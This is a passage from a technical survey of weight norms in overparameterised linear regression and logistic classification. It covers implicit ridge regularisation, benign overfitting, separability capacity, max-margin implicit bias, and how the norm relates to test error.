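Richards and colleagues plot the test error and not the norm, but one of their special cases gives a simple formula for both. Let half the features have variance ρ₁ and half have variance ρ₂, and let n equal the number of strong features. The implicit ridge is then √(ρ₁ρ₂), the noise part of the squared norm is σ²/√(ρ₁ρ₂), and the test-error variance is

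(σ²/2)(√(ρ₁/ρ₂) + √(ρ₂/ρ₁)).

With ρ₁ = 1, reducing ρ₂ from 1 to 0.01 raises the noise part of the squared norm from σ² to 10σ² and the test-error variance from σ² to about 5σ². Reducing ρ₂ further to 0.0001 raises them to 100σ² and 50σ². Adding samples beyond this point can bring the test error back down but cannot reduce the norm.

Weak features can also regularise so strongly that any explicit penalty makes predictions worse. In the same half-and-half model, Richards and colleagues give a condition under which a small penalty raises the test error. The true weights must be larger on the strong features, and the signal must be large compared with the noise. For variances of 1 and 0.1, with all the signal in the strong features, r² must be at least about 33 times σ². If the true weights have the same typical size on all features, the best penalty is always positive when there is noise.

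Richards and colleagues also consider deliberately adding pure-noise features to a set of strong ones and tuning the variance of the added features. As the number of added features grows, the test error of the ridgeless fit approaches that of the best ridge regression on the strong features alone. The implicit ridge from the added features replaces the explicit one, so tuning their variance amounts to choosing a penalty.

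### Power-law variances have no threshold

The step at n = 100 exists because there is a gap between the strong and the weak variances. Suppose instead that there are infinitely many features and that feature k has variance k⁻ᵃ for some a above 1. The number of samples then never reaches the number of features. Replacing the sum in the implicit-ridge equation by an integral gives

λ* ≈ C n⁻ᵃ, with C = [(π/a)/sin(π/a)]ᵃ,

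so the noise part of the squared norm is about σ²nᵃ/C. For a = 2 it is about 4,100σ² at n = 100, 16,300σ² at n = 200 and 406,000σ² at n = 1,000. Doubling the number of samples roughly quadruples it at every sample size, so no particular load marks the start of the growth.

The proportional limit requires p/n to stay finite, so it does not cover infinitely many features. Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, prove that the same test-error formulas remain accurate for many such spectra. Their guarantees are multiplicative, so the ratio of the true value to the predicted one tends to 1. A guarantee with a fixed additive error would be of little use when the test error goes to zero.

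For power laws with a above 1, the formulas predict a bias that vanishes as n grows and a variance that levels off at (a − 1)σ². With a = 2, the error from noise in the training labels therefore approaches σ² as the data set grows. Cheng and Montanari prove the full result for a small explicit penalty that shrinks with n, and separately extend the variance formula to the ridgeless fit.

In the borderline case a = 1, the variances must include an extra logarithmic factor, such as 1/(k(1 + log k)ᵇ) with b above 1, because otherwise their sum would be infinite. To leading order, the test-error variance falls as (b − 1)σ²/log n, while the noise part of the squared norm grows as (b − 1)σ²n(log n)ᵇ⁻¹. With b = 2, increasing the sample size from a thousand to a million halves the test-error variance, from about 0.14σ² to 0.07σ², and multiplies the noise part of the squared norm by about 2,000.

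Cheng and Montanari also evaluated the ridgeless fit numerically for both kinds of spectrum, using Gaussian features and true weights of 1 on the 100 strongest features and 0 elsewhere. In both cases the bias fell as the sample size grew. When a was above 1, the variance rose and then levelled off, while for a = 1 it fell very slowly. They simulated 20 data sets at each sample size, and the results stayed close to the predicted curves, even in cases their theorems do not cover. With n fixed at 500, the best explicit penalty was positive for some spectra and zero for others.

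A spectrum can also combine steps with an overall power law. Cheng and Montanari analyse feature variances that form a staircase, in which each block of equal variances has more features and a lower variance than the one before. For example, suppose each block has ten times as many features as the last, each with one ten-thousandth of the variance. The variance formula then gives a peak of about 17σ² whenever the number of samples n reaches the total number of features up to the end of a block, and a minimum of about 0.9σ² between peaks. This cycle repeats with every tenfold increase in n. The norm rises throughout, with a new step at the end of each block.

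### Benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, ask when a minimum-norm interpolator can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the true weights. Their answer depends on the features that remain after removing the k strongest. With the variances in decreasing order, they define two effective ranks of this tail:

rₖ = (Σᵢ₎ₖ sᵢ)/sₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σᵢ₎ₖ sᵢ)²/(Σᵢ₎ₖ sᵢ²),

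where each sum runs over the features after the k-th. If all the variances in the tail are equal, both ranks equal the number of features in it. Otherwise both are smaller than that number, and rₖ is never larger than Rₖ.

Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a fixed multiple of n. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, the noise contributes an amount to the test error that matches

σ²(k*/n + n/R),

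up to constant factors, where R is the value of Rₖ at k = k*. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* strong weights from n samples. The second is the error from the noise that the tail has fitted, which is small if the tail has many more directions than there are samples. In the strong-and-weak example with n = 1,000, taking k* = 100 gives R = 10,000. Each term is then 0.1σ², and their sum of 0.2σ² is close to the value of 0.22σ² in the table. If k* is not a small fraction of n, the expected test error stays above a fixed multiple of σ².

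The model must learn the signal as well as fit the noise harmlessly. Bartlett and colleagues therefore require r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, to be small compared with n. Equal variances do not meet this condition, which is why the fit at γ = 10 in the running example does little better than predicting zero.

A sequence of problems is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all go to zero. Few fixed infinite lists of variances meet these conditions. Among variances of the form k⁻ᵃ(log(k + 1))⁻ᵇ, Bartlett and colleagues show that only those with a = 1 and b > 1 are benign. Many more choices are benign if the number of features p is finite and grows with the sample size n. Even exponentially decaying variances become benign when the same small amount ε is added to each of the p variances, provided that p grows faster than n and the total added variance εp is small compared with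 n but not exponentially small.

The benign conditions force the weight norm to diverge. Each term of the implicit-ridge equation is at most sⱼ/λ*, so n is at most the total variance divided by λ*. The noise part of the squared norm is therefore at least

σ²n/Σⱼ sⱼ.

If the largest variance is 1, the sum in the denominator equals r₀. Benign overfitting requires r₀/n to go to zero, so this lower bound goes to infinity. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives an upper bound of a similar form. Apart from a factor close to 1, the norm is at most the norm of the true weights plus σ√n divided by the typical length of the tail of an example. In the strong-and-weak example at n = 1,000, the second term is about 100σ, while the square root of the exact noise part is 99.4σ.

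This large norm can still increase the test error if the inputs change after training. Suppose the variance of the weak features rises from 0.00001 in training to 0.001 in use, which is still a thousandth of the variance of the strong features. At n = 1,000, the weak weights' contribution to the test error then rises from about 0.1σ² to 9.9σ². Han and Xu extend the error formulas to such shifts.

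Han and Xu also compare the two accounts of implicit regularisation. The benign-overfitting argument is used to find variances whose tail acts approximately like a ridge penalty on the strong features, and its bounds leave constant factors unspecified. The equation for λ* also gives the leading constant, but it requires stricter assumptions about how n and p grow.

Later work commonly distinguishes benign overfitting from tempered and catastrophic overfitting. Overfitting is tempered if the excess test error settles at a positive finite value as n grows, as with power-law variances and a above 1. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit, as when each feature has half the variance of the one before. In that example, with each added sample, the formulas taken at face value give a test-error variance that grows by about 0.7σ² and a squared norm that roughly doubles. The norm diverges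 in all three cases, so its divergence alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Most of these results assume the Euclidean norm and features built from independent components without heavy tails. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to minimum-norm fits under other norms. For some of these norms, including the sum of absolute values, whether overfitting is benign can depend strongly on whether the data are Gaussian, and not only on the feature variances.

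### Samples per effective dimension as a critical quantity

At the implicit ridge, the effective dimension equals n by definition. The number of samples per effective dimension is therefore 1 for every ridgeless fit with more features than samples, so we cannot use this ratio in place of the load n/p to locate a transition.

The ratio is informative only if the penalty used to measure the effective dimension does not depend on n. In the strong-and-weak example, the effective dimension stays close to 100 over a tenfold range of penalties (92 at λ = 0.1 and 109 at λ = 0.01), and the norm steps near n = 100. For power-law variances with a = 2, the same change in penalty raises the effective dimension from about 4.5 to 15. Every sample size then matches the effective dimension at some penalty, so no sample size stands out.

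Peaks in the test error depend on D, a stricter count of features than the effective dimension. The variance σ²D/(n − D) becomes large only when D is close to n. In the strong-and-weak example, n/D is 2.0 at n = 50, falls to 1.07 at n = 100, and returns to 2.0 by n = 200. For power-law variances, n/D tends to a/(a − 1), which is 2 for a = 2, so there is no peak. When the variances are equal, n/D is γ, and D reaches n at the same load at which λ* reaches zero. Unequal variances allow D to come close to n while λ* is still well above zero. This happens in the strong-and-weak example at n = 100, where the test error peaks while the norm is still rising.

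## Classification losses: infinite norm below capacity, finite norm above it

The ridgeless norm is infinite at every load below the capacity under the logistic loss, but at one load at most under the square loss. The capacity is the highest load at which some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. It is two examples per weight for random labels and higher if the labels depend on the features. A positive penalty or limited training time keeps the norm finite, and the norm then depends mainly on the margin.

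### Why the minimiser can be infinite

Each example now has a label y of +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of its score xᵀw. The quantity y·xᵀw is the example's margin, which is positive if the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is the average over examples of

log(1 + exp(−y·xᵀw)).

If some w gives every example a positive margin, scaling w up keeps lowering the loss, and *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) proves that no finite weights minimise the loss. Statisticians call a minimiser of this loss a maximum likelihood estimate, so in this case no such estimate exists.

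A finite minimiser requires the two classes to overlap. Candès and Sur (2018) explain in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that the classes overlap when every nonzero weight vector classifies at least one example correctly and at least one incorrectly. The loss then eventually rises in every direction. In the borderline case, the best weight vectors put some examples exactly on the boundary and none on the wrong side. This case also has no finite minimiser, but it has probability zero when the features are continuous.

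A model with one weight shows how the norm depends on the amount of overlap. Each example's signed feature is its feature times its label, so a positive weight classifies the example correctly if the signed feature is positive. The loss here is the exponential loss exp(−margin), which is simpler than the logistic loss and almost equal to it when the margin is large. With signed features 1 and 0.1, the total loss exp(−w) + exp(−0.1w) keeps falling as w grows. With signed features 1 and −0.1, the total loss exp(−w) + exp(0.1w) has its minimum at w = log(10)/1.1, or about 2.1. Moving the second feature to −0.01 raises the minimiser to 4.6, and moving it to −0.001 raises it to 6.9. The minimiser is finite whenever the classes overlap, but it grows without limit as the overlap disappears.

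### Cover's count for random labels

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of the 2ⁿ ways of labelling n examples a linear classifier with p weights can reproduce. Let C(n, p) be that number, and suppose that no p of the examples are linearly dependent. Now add one more example, x. Each labelling that was possible before remains possible with at least one label for x. Both labels are possible if some separating boundary passes exactly through x. The weight vector of such a boundary is perpendicular to x, which leaves p − 1 free weights, so this happens for C(n, p − 1) of the labellings. Therefore

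C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1).

With three examples and two weights, for instance, 6 of the 8 labellings are possible. Dividing the general solution by 2ⁿ gives the probability that random labels are separable, which Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2026), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, state in a form due to Wendel:

(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ × [sum over k from 0 to p − 1 of the binomial coefficient "n − 1 choose k"].

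This is the probability of getting fewer than p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At n = 2p it is exactly one half, for every p. With 100 weights, the probability is about 93% for 180 examples and 9% for 220. With 1,000 weights and 2,200 examples, it is about one in 100,000. As n and p grow in proportion, the probability tends to 1 at loads below 2 and to 0 at loads above 2.

Sur, Chen and Candès (2017), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, show that for Gaussian features and random labels, the norm of the minimiser is infinite if p/n is above 1/2 and finite if it is below. Their proof of the infinite side uses a theorem from convex geometry. The signed scores that a linear model can produce on n examples form a random p-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, and separating the data means finding a vector in this subspace whose entries are all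 positive. The "statistical dimension" of a cone is the average squared length of a standard normal vector after projection onto the cone. By the theorem, a random p-dimensional subspace meets the cone with high probability if p plus the cone's statistical dimension is more than n. Projecting onto the cone of positive vectors sets the negative entries to zero, which removes half the squared length on average, so its statistical dimension is n/2. The condition is then p + n/2 > n, or p/n > 1/2.

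The capacity does not depend on the feature variances. Candès and Sur point out that multiplying the features by any invertible matrix preserves the existence of a separating boundary, because the weights can be adjusted to undo the multiplication. In the earlier example with 100 strong and 10,000 weak features, the capacity for random labels is therefore 20,200 examples, although the strong features alone could separate only about 200. Beyond about 200 examples, separation also requires the weak features, which need large weights, so the margin is small relative to the weight norm.

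### Labels that depend on the features

Labels that depend on the features are easier to separate. Candès and Sur assume that the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀβ)), where β holds the true weights. When the features have variance one, the signal strength r is the length of β. At r = 0 the labels are independent of the features, and as r grows they agree with the sign of xᵀβ more often.

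To find the capacity, they first rotate the features so that only the first one carries signal. After multiplication by the label, the other features are still pure noise, but the first becomes a variable V that is more often positive than negative. A separating boundary can now use V together with the noise features. The cone that the random subspace has to meet is therefore larger, since it contains every vector that becomes positive after adding a multiple of the V values. Its statistical dimension is n(1 − h), where

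h(r) = minimum over t of E[(tV − Z)₊²],

Z is a standard normal variable independent of V, and (·)₊ replaces negative values by zero. The probability that the data are separable tends to 1 if p/n is above h(r) and to 0 if it is below, so the capacity is 1/h(r).

At r = 0, V is a standard normal variable. Then tV − Z is symmetric with variance 1 + t², the expectation is (1 + t²)/2, and the minimum is 1/2 at t = 0, which recovers Cover's result. For stronger signals the minimum has to be computed numerically, which gives a capacity of about 2.28 examples per weight at r = 1, 3.07 at r = √5 and 5.4 at r = 5. As r goes to infinity, h(r) goes to zero and the capacity goes to infinity.

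Unbalanced classes also raise the capacity if the model has an intercept, a constant added to every score. When 90% of labels are +1 and the labels are unrelated to the features, the theoretical threshold is p/n = 0.255, or about 3.9 examples per weight. Candès and Sur simulated this case with 4,000 examples, running 50 trials at each setting. A finite minimiser existed in every trial with p/n below 0.24 and in none with p/n above 0.28. They prove that the width of the transition in p/n shrinks like 1/√n.

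These results keep r fixed while n grows, whereas Chardon and colleagues give bounds for any finite n, p and r with Gaussian features. Let B be the larger of r and 2.72. If n is at least a constant times B(p + t), a finite minimiser exists with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ. If n is below a smaller constant times B(p + t), with p at least 70 and t at least 1, that probability is at most 1 − e⁻ᵗ. The number of examples needed for a finite norm is therefore proportional to Bp, but the constants are not sharp, so these bounds don't replace the exact threshold.

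When the signal is strong, the separating weights need not be close to the true ones. With r = 5, 1,000 weights and 4,000 examples, the true weights misclassify about 11% of the examples, or more than 400. Yet the load of 4 is below the capacity of 5.4, so some other weight vector almost certainly classifies all 4,000 correctly. Chardon and colleagues describe this as the combined effect of the signal, which makes most labels agree with the true weights, and the large number of weights, which gives enough freedom to fit the exceptions.

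How far this extends beyond Gaussian features depends on the signal. In *Universality of max-margin classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023) prove that a Gaussian model with the same covariances gives the correct threshold in the proportional limit for independent non-Gaussian features and for some nonlinear random features. Chardon and colleagues find that light tails are not enough when the signal is strong, because the dependence on B becomes exponential for some light-tailed features. If the features take only the values +1 and −1, the result can also depend on the direction of the true weights.

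### The finite norm above capacity

Above capacity the minimiser is finite, but it can be much longer than the true weight vector. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, derive its limiting distribution. Each fitted weight is approximately the true weight multiplied by a factor above 1, plus independent Gaussian noise. For r² = 5, where the capacity is 3.07, the factor is 1.17 at a load of 10 and 1.50 at a load of 5. With unit-variance features, the squared norm of the fit, including the noise, is about 7.9 at a load of 10 and 15.7 at a load of 5. The squared norm is therefore almost 60% too large even with ten examples per weight, which is safe by a common rule of thumb.

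Simulations at a load of 10 agree closely with this theory. With 800 weights, the average multiplier over 68,000 runs was 1.1681, against a predicted 1.1678. The inflated weights make the model overconfident by pushing its predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1.

The calculated multiplier diverges as the load falls to the capacity. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, prove a similar divergence in a related model with an intercept and the same label for all examples. The weights other than the intercept converge to a finite vector if p/n is below 1/2, and the norm of this vector goes to infinity as p/n rises to 1/2. As in the one-weight model, this happens because when the examples are almost separable, the few that prevent separation add little to the loss until the weights are very large.

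### Gardner's formula for the largest margin

Below capacity the weights can grow without limit, so margins are comparable only when the length of the weight vector is fixed. Let m be the largest margin that a weight vector of length 1 can give every example at once. To give every example a margin of at least 1, the weights must have length at least 1/m.

In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated the load at which a given m is just reachable for random labels. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) describes the method. Gardner considered all weight vectors of a fixed length and asked what fraction of them give every example the required margin. This fraction shrinks as examples are added, and any two weight vectors that still satisfy the requirement become more alike. At capacity they coincide. With features of variance one, the result is

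α(m) = 1 / E[(m − G)₊²],

where G is a standard normal variable.

Gardner's derivation used the replica method, which is not rigorous. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) gives a short proof for m ≥ 0, following earlier rigorous proofs. The proof compares the random feature matrix with two random vectors, one with an entry per example and one with an entry per weight. A margin of m is reachable if the vector with entries (m − Gᵢ)₊ is shorter than a vector of p standard normal entries. The squared lengths are about n·E[(m − G)₊²] and p, so the condition is n/p < α(m).

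For m = 0 the expectation is half the variance of G, or 1/2, so α(0) = 2, in agreement with Cover. Near m = 0 the expectation grows at the rate 2E[(−G)₊] = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Hence

α(m) ≈ 1/(0.5 + 0.80m) ≈ 2 − 3.2m,

and so m ≈ (2 − α)/3.2. The norm needed for a margin of 1 therefore grows as 3.2/(2 − α) when the load approaches capacity from below.

The table gives values from the full formula. Its last column shows the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator for the same random labels, computed from the square-loss formulas with noise variance 1.

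| Load α = n/p | Largest margin m | Smallest norm with every margin at least 1 | Smallest norm with every margin exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 5.4 | no exact fit |
| 1.9 | 0.032 | 31 | no exact fit |
| 1.99 | 0.0031 | 318 | no exact fit |

Fitting labels of ±1 exactly gives every example a margin of 1, so the interpolator is one of the vectors with margins of at least 1. At a load of 0.5, it is almost the shortest of them. Near a load of 1, the square-loss threshold, fitting the labels exactly requires a very large norm, while the smallest norm that gives margins of at least 1 has no peak there.

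*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) extends the calculation to labels that depend on the features and to unequal feature variances. With equal variances, the largest margin still falls to zero at capacity, and stronger signals give larger margins at the same load. Simulations with 800 weights agree closely with the predicted margins. Far below capacity, m approaches √(p/n) regardless of the signal.

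### How penalties and training time limit the norm

In practice the norm is always finite, because training uses a positive penalty or stops after a finite number of steps. The norm then depends on the margin, and only logarithmically on the penalty or the training time.

Let ŵ be the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so that its length is 1/m. Scaling it by a factor g gives margins of at least g. If every example had a margin of exactly g, the exponential loss with a penalty of λ times the squared norm would be

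exp(−g) + λg²/m².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

g + log g = log(m²/(2λ)).

For very small λ the term log(1/λ) dominates the right-hand side, so g is roughly log(1/λ) and the norm is

‖w‖ ≈ log(1/λ)/m.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, prove this without assuming equal margins. For the exponential loss and almost every separable data set, the penalised solution is log(1/λ)·ŵ plus an error that grows no faster than log log(1/λ). They expect the result to hold for other exponential-tailed losses, including the logistic loss.

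The error term matters at ordinary penalties. With random labels, a load of 1 and λ = 10⁻⁶, the rule gives a norm of about 29, while the equation for g gives about 20. At a load of 1.9, where the margin is about fifteen times smaller, the two values are about 430 and 150. Reducing λ to 10⁻¹² has less effect than this increase in load, raising the equation's value at a load of 1 to about 47.

Among loads below capacity, the norm at a fixed small penalty is therefore largest just under capacity, but the rule fails if the load is too close to capacity. The average logistic loss at zero weights is log 2, so the penalty term at the minimum cannot exceed log 2 and the norm cannot exceed √(0.69/λ). For λ = 10⁻⁶ this limit is about 830, but the rule gives about 4,400 at a load of 1.99. The rule applies when the margin is fixed and positive and the penalty goes to zero, and a smaller margin requires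 a smaller penalty. A positive penalty therefore replaces the jump from an infinite to a finite norm with a smooth curve when the norm is plotted against the load.

Gradient descent produces the same vector with no penalty at all. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that for separable data and a small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

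w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets. The norm therefore grows as log(t)/m, and the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ, which has the largest margin of any direction. The starting point affects only the remainder, whereas under the square loss it can change which exact fit gradient descent reaches.

The proof uses the fact that an example with margin g contributes to each step in proportion to exp(−g). As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate, and the contributions of all others become negligible. The weights therefore end up pointing along a combination of the examples closest to the boundary, with nonnegative coefficients. This is the condition that characterises ŵ. If the smallest margin is g, each step increases it by an amount proportional to exp(−g), so g ≈ log t.

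The loss falls as 1/t, but for almost all data sets the error in the direction of the weights falls only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the loss about a thousandfold and doubles the leading term of the norm, but only halves the error in the direction. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence may be why continued training can improve a classifier whose training loss is already tiny.

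A small margin also delays the start of this growth. For logistic regression with any constant step size η, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that the component of the weights along the maximum-margin direction is at least

log(t)/m + log(ηm²/2)/m.

If m is small, the second term is a large negative number, so the bound does not guarantee any growth until t exceeds 2/(ηm²). A short training run close to capacity can therefore end with a norm well below log(t)/m.

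Convergence to the maximum-margin direction depends on the algorithm and the loss, as convergence to the minimum-norm fit does for the square loss. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the direction that maximises the margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adaptive methods such as Adam also change the result. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) proves convergence to the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the margin, and shows that it fails for losses with heavier tails.

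### The two kinds of blow-up compared

The table compares the logistic loss with the square loss for features of equal variance, where γ = p/n is the inverse of the load and σ² is the noise variance.

| | Square loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ridgeless norm is infinite | Only at a load of 1 | At every load below capacity, which is 2 for random labels |
| Rate of divergence | Squared norm grows as σ²/\|γ − 1\| near the threshold, and as σ²/(2√λ) at the threshold | Norm grows as log(1/λ)/m, or log(t)/m, at a fixed load below capacity |
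| Training loss | Exactly zero up to a load of 1, then σ²(1 − γ) | Approaches zero below capacity without reaching it, positive above |
| Is noise needed? | Yes, or missing features that act as noise | No |

Repeating a fit with smaller and smaller penalties can distinguish the two patterns. Under the square loss, the norm levels off at any load other than 1. Under the logistic loss, it also levels off above capacity, but below capacity each tenfold reduction in the penalty eventually adds about 2.3/m to the norm. Just above capacity, or close to the square-loss threshold, the norm levels off only at very small penalties, so a few fits at moderate penalties may not show which pattern holds.

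Label noise makes the square-loss norm diverge at the threshold, but it keeps the logistic norm finite above capacity. The logistic loss has a finite minimiser only if the classes overlap, and random label errors create that overlap. If every label instead equals the sign of xᵀβ, the true weights classify every example correctly however many there are, so the logistic norm is infinite at every load.

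## What the weight norm says about test error

A model with many more weights than samples can still predict well, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how badly it can overfit. An older proposal is to measure the size of the weights instead. A linear model's predictions at two inputs differ by at most the weight norm times the distance between the inputs, so a model with small weights cannot fit labels that change sharply between similar inputs.

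Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, give a standard formal version. Take every weight vector of norm at most B, attach random labels of ±1 to the n training inputs, and record how strongly the best of these vectors correlates with the labels. On average the correlation is at most

B √(E‖x‖²/n),

where E‖x‖² is the mean squared length of an input. The number of weights does not appear. If B and the input length stay fixed, the limit goes to zero as n grows, which leaves little room for fitting noise.

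The weight norm seems to explain the second descent of the test error. Gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, and beyond the interpolation threshold, this norm decreases as the model gets larger. We can check this explanation in linear models because the norm and the test error both have exact formulas.

### One norm, two test errors

Wang and colleagues combine the two formulas so that the load drops out. Let N be the expected squared norm of the ridgeless fit, r² the squared length of the true weights and σ² the noise variance. With equal feature variances of 1, the test error is

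N − r² for n > p,

√((N − r² + σ²)² + 4r²σ²) − σ² for n < p.

The first expression is a straight line and the second is one branch of a hyperbola. The table shows a model with 500 weights, r² = 10 and σ² = 1 as the number of samples grows.

| Samples n | Squared norm N | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 | 8.25 |
| 250 | 6 | 6 |
| 342 | 9 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 12 | 6 |
| 475 | 28.5 | 19.5 |
| 525 | 30 | 20 |
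| 750 | 12 | 2 |
| 1,500 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The squared norm is 12 at both 400 and 750 samples, but the test error is 6 at 400 and 2 at 750. With 400 samples, the squared norm consists of 8 units of signal and 4 of noise. The fit misses the other 2 units of signal, which add to the 4 units of noise to give an error of 6. With 750 samples, the fit contains all 10 units of signal and only 2 of noise, so the error is 2. The norm alone does not determine the test error, which depends on how the total divides between signal and noise.

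For the same reason, a smaller norm can go with a larger test error. On the hyperbola, the test error falls as the norm grows, until N reaches r² − σ², which is 9 here. Up to that point, the additional signal in the fit reduces the error more than the additional noise increases it.

Wang and colleagues find that with the best ridge penalty, the test error is exactly r² − N, so a larger norm always goes with a lower test error. At this penalty, rescaling the fit cannot reduce the error, so the remaining error is on average perpendicular to the fit. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up to r².

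Unequal variances change only the slope of the line, which becomes p/Σⱼ(1/sⱼ), where sⱼ is the variance of feature j. In the earlier example with 100 strong and 10,000 weak features, the slope is about 0.00001, which is why such a large norm added so little test error.

### More samples or more features

For random-feature models with p features, Wang and colleagues find that the over-parameterised branch has the lower test error at equal norm, the opposite of the ranking in the linear case. The rankings differ because in the linear case the number of weights is fixed and the number of samples varies, whereas Wang and colleagues fix the number of samples and increase p.

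For p > n, the random-feature test error is

λ* N + a constant,

where λ* is the implicit ridge for n samples of the underlying components from which the random features are built. Neither λ* nor the constant depends on p, so adding features moves the model down a straight line, lowering the norm and the test error together.

Suppose there are 200 underlying components of equal variance, 100 samples, a signal of 10 and a noise variance of 1. Then λ* is 1 and the constant is zero, so the test error equals the squared norm. Both are 12 with 200 random features and 8 with 400, and both approach 6 as the number of features grows further. Below the threshold, a model with 64 features also has a squared norm of about 8, but its test error is about 21. Its features miss 68% of the signal, which then acts as noise.

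The models with equal norm differ in sample size in the linear example, where the better fit has 750 samples instead of 400, and in the number of features in the random-feature example, where the better fit has 400 instead of 64. Being on one side of the threshold is not an advantage in itself.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the random-feature curves that plotting test error against the norm instead of the parameter count removes double descent but preserves a phase transition. As p grows towards n, the norm increases and the test error first falls and then rises, tracing the classical U shape. Once p exceeds n, the norm decreases and the test error follows a different, lower curve. The phase transition is the switch between these two curves. The test error does not fall a second time on either curve as the norm increases.

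Plotting test error against the norm therefore removes the second descent, but one value of the norm corresponds to two test errors. Simulations with 100 samples follow the predicted curves, so this ambiguity is not an artefact of the infinite-size theory. Wang and colleagues prefer the Euclidean norm to two capacity measures that ignore the labels, though they do not claim it is the best measure. The first alternative, effective dimension, rises steadily as samples are added to a linear model, so plotting test error against it still shows double descent. The second, a variance-based count of effective parameters, captures the error from noise but misses the bias.

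Even the direction of the relation between weight norm and test error depends on the regime. When the model size and the penalty both scale as powers of n, Wang and colleagues write the test error as a power of n times a power of the norm. They identify five regimes for hard-to-learn targets, and the norm's exponent is positive in four of them and negative in the fifth.

### When enlarging the fit lowers the test error

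If a small norm were the cause of good predictions, multiplying all the weights by a number above 1 should make predictions worse. Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, shows that it can make them better. The test error of c·ŵ is a quadratic function of c, and its minimum is at

c = E[ŵᵀΣβ] / E[ŵᵀΣŵ],

where β holds the true weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. With equal variances and noise, this factor is below 1. For the model with 500 weights and 400 samples it is 8/12, and shrinking the fit by a third reduces the test error from 6 to about 4.7.

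Strongly unequal variances can push the factor above 1. Suppose there are 100 samples, 10 strong features of variance 1 and a million weak features of variance 0.0001. The true weights lie only on the strong features and have a squared length of 1, and the noise variance is 1. The weak features have a total variance of 100 and create an implicit ridge of about 1.05. The fit therefore recovers the strong weights at 49% of their true size, and its test error is about 0.29. Multiplying every weight by 1.8 lowers the test error to about 0.11 while more than tripling the squared norm. The rescaled model no longer fits the training data, because its predictions are 1.8 times the training labels.

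Freeman also gives a geometric explanation for the case without noise, where the minimum-norm fit is the projection of β onto the span of the data. The recovered and missed parts of β are perpendicular, but if the variances are unequal, their predictions can be positively correlated. Enlarging the recovered part then makes up for some of the missing predictions. With equal variances there is no such correlation on average, so without noise the best factor is exactly 1.

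The theorem covers Gaussian features in the regime where p/n goes to infinity. After rescaling so that the average feature variance and the variance of the signal are both 1, it requires

βᵀΣ²β > (1 + σ²) tr(Σ²)/p.

The left side is the average feature variance weighted by each feature's share of the signal, while the average on the right weights each feature by its own variance. The signal must therefore be concentrated in the high-variance features, and more so when there is more noise. The theorem also limits the largest variance to a small fraction of p/n and excludes extremely small variances.

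In some cases the improvement vanishes as n grows, but Freeman proves that in others enlarging the fit removes a fixed fraction of the test error, even if the signal becomes negligible compared with the noise. The best enlargement factor is unknown in practice, so Freeman estimates it by splitting the data, fitting a minimum-norm interpolator to each part and adding the fits. Enlarging the fit also helps in experiments on real data sets and simulated non-Gaussian features.

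### Zero and negative ridge penalties

An explicit ridge penalty adds to the implicit ridge. If the weak features already supply the right amount of regularisation, the best explicit penalty is zero, and if they supply too much, it is negative.

In the example with a million weak features, the best explicit penalty is about −0.86. It lowers the implicit ridge from 1.05 to about 0.15 and gives a test error of about 0.105, slightly lower than the 0.115 from rescaling. Freeman points out that rescaling enlarges the fit by the same factor in every direction, while a negative penalty enlarges it most in the weakest directions of the training data. Correcting the shrinkage in each direction separately, so that the fit has no bias, makes the test error diverge.

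Freeman summarises earlier results on negative penalties. Kobak and colleagues found data sets on which the best penalty was negative, and proved that the best penalty is zero or negative in a model with a few strong directions. Richards and colleagues, and separately Wu and Xu, found that a negative penalty is best when a strong signal lies mainly in the strong features, as in the case described earlier. In that case, a positive penalty adds bias without reducing the variance.

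Wu and Xu also found that the effect requires more weights than samples, because otherwise there is no implicit ridge for a negative penalty to cancel. Patil and colleagues found that when the training and test inputs come from different distributions, a negative penalty can help even in an under-parameterised model or when the training features have equal variances.

The best norm balances missed signal against fitted noise. The minimum-norm fit can have a norm above or below this value, so larger weights are not better in general.

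### Can a norm bound explain interpolation?

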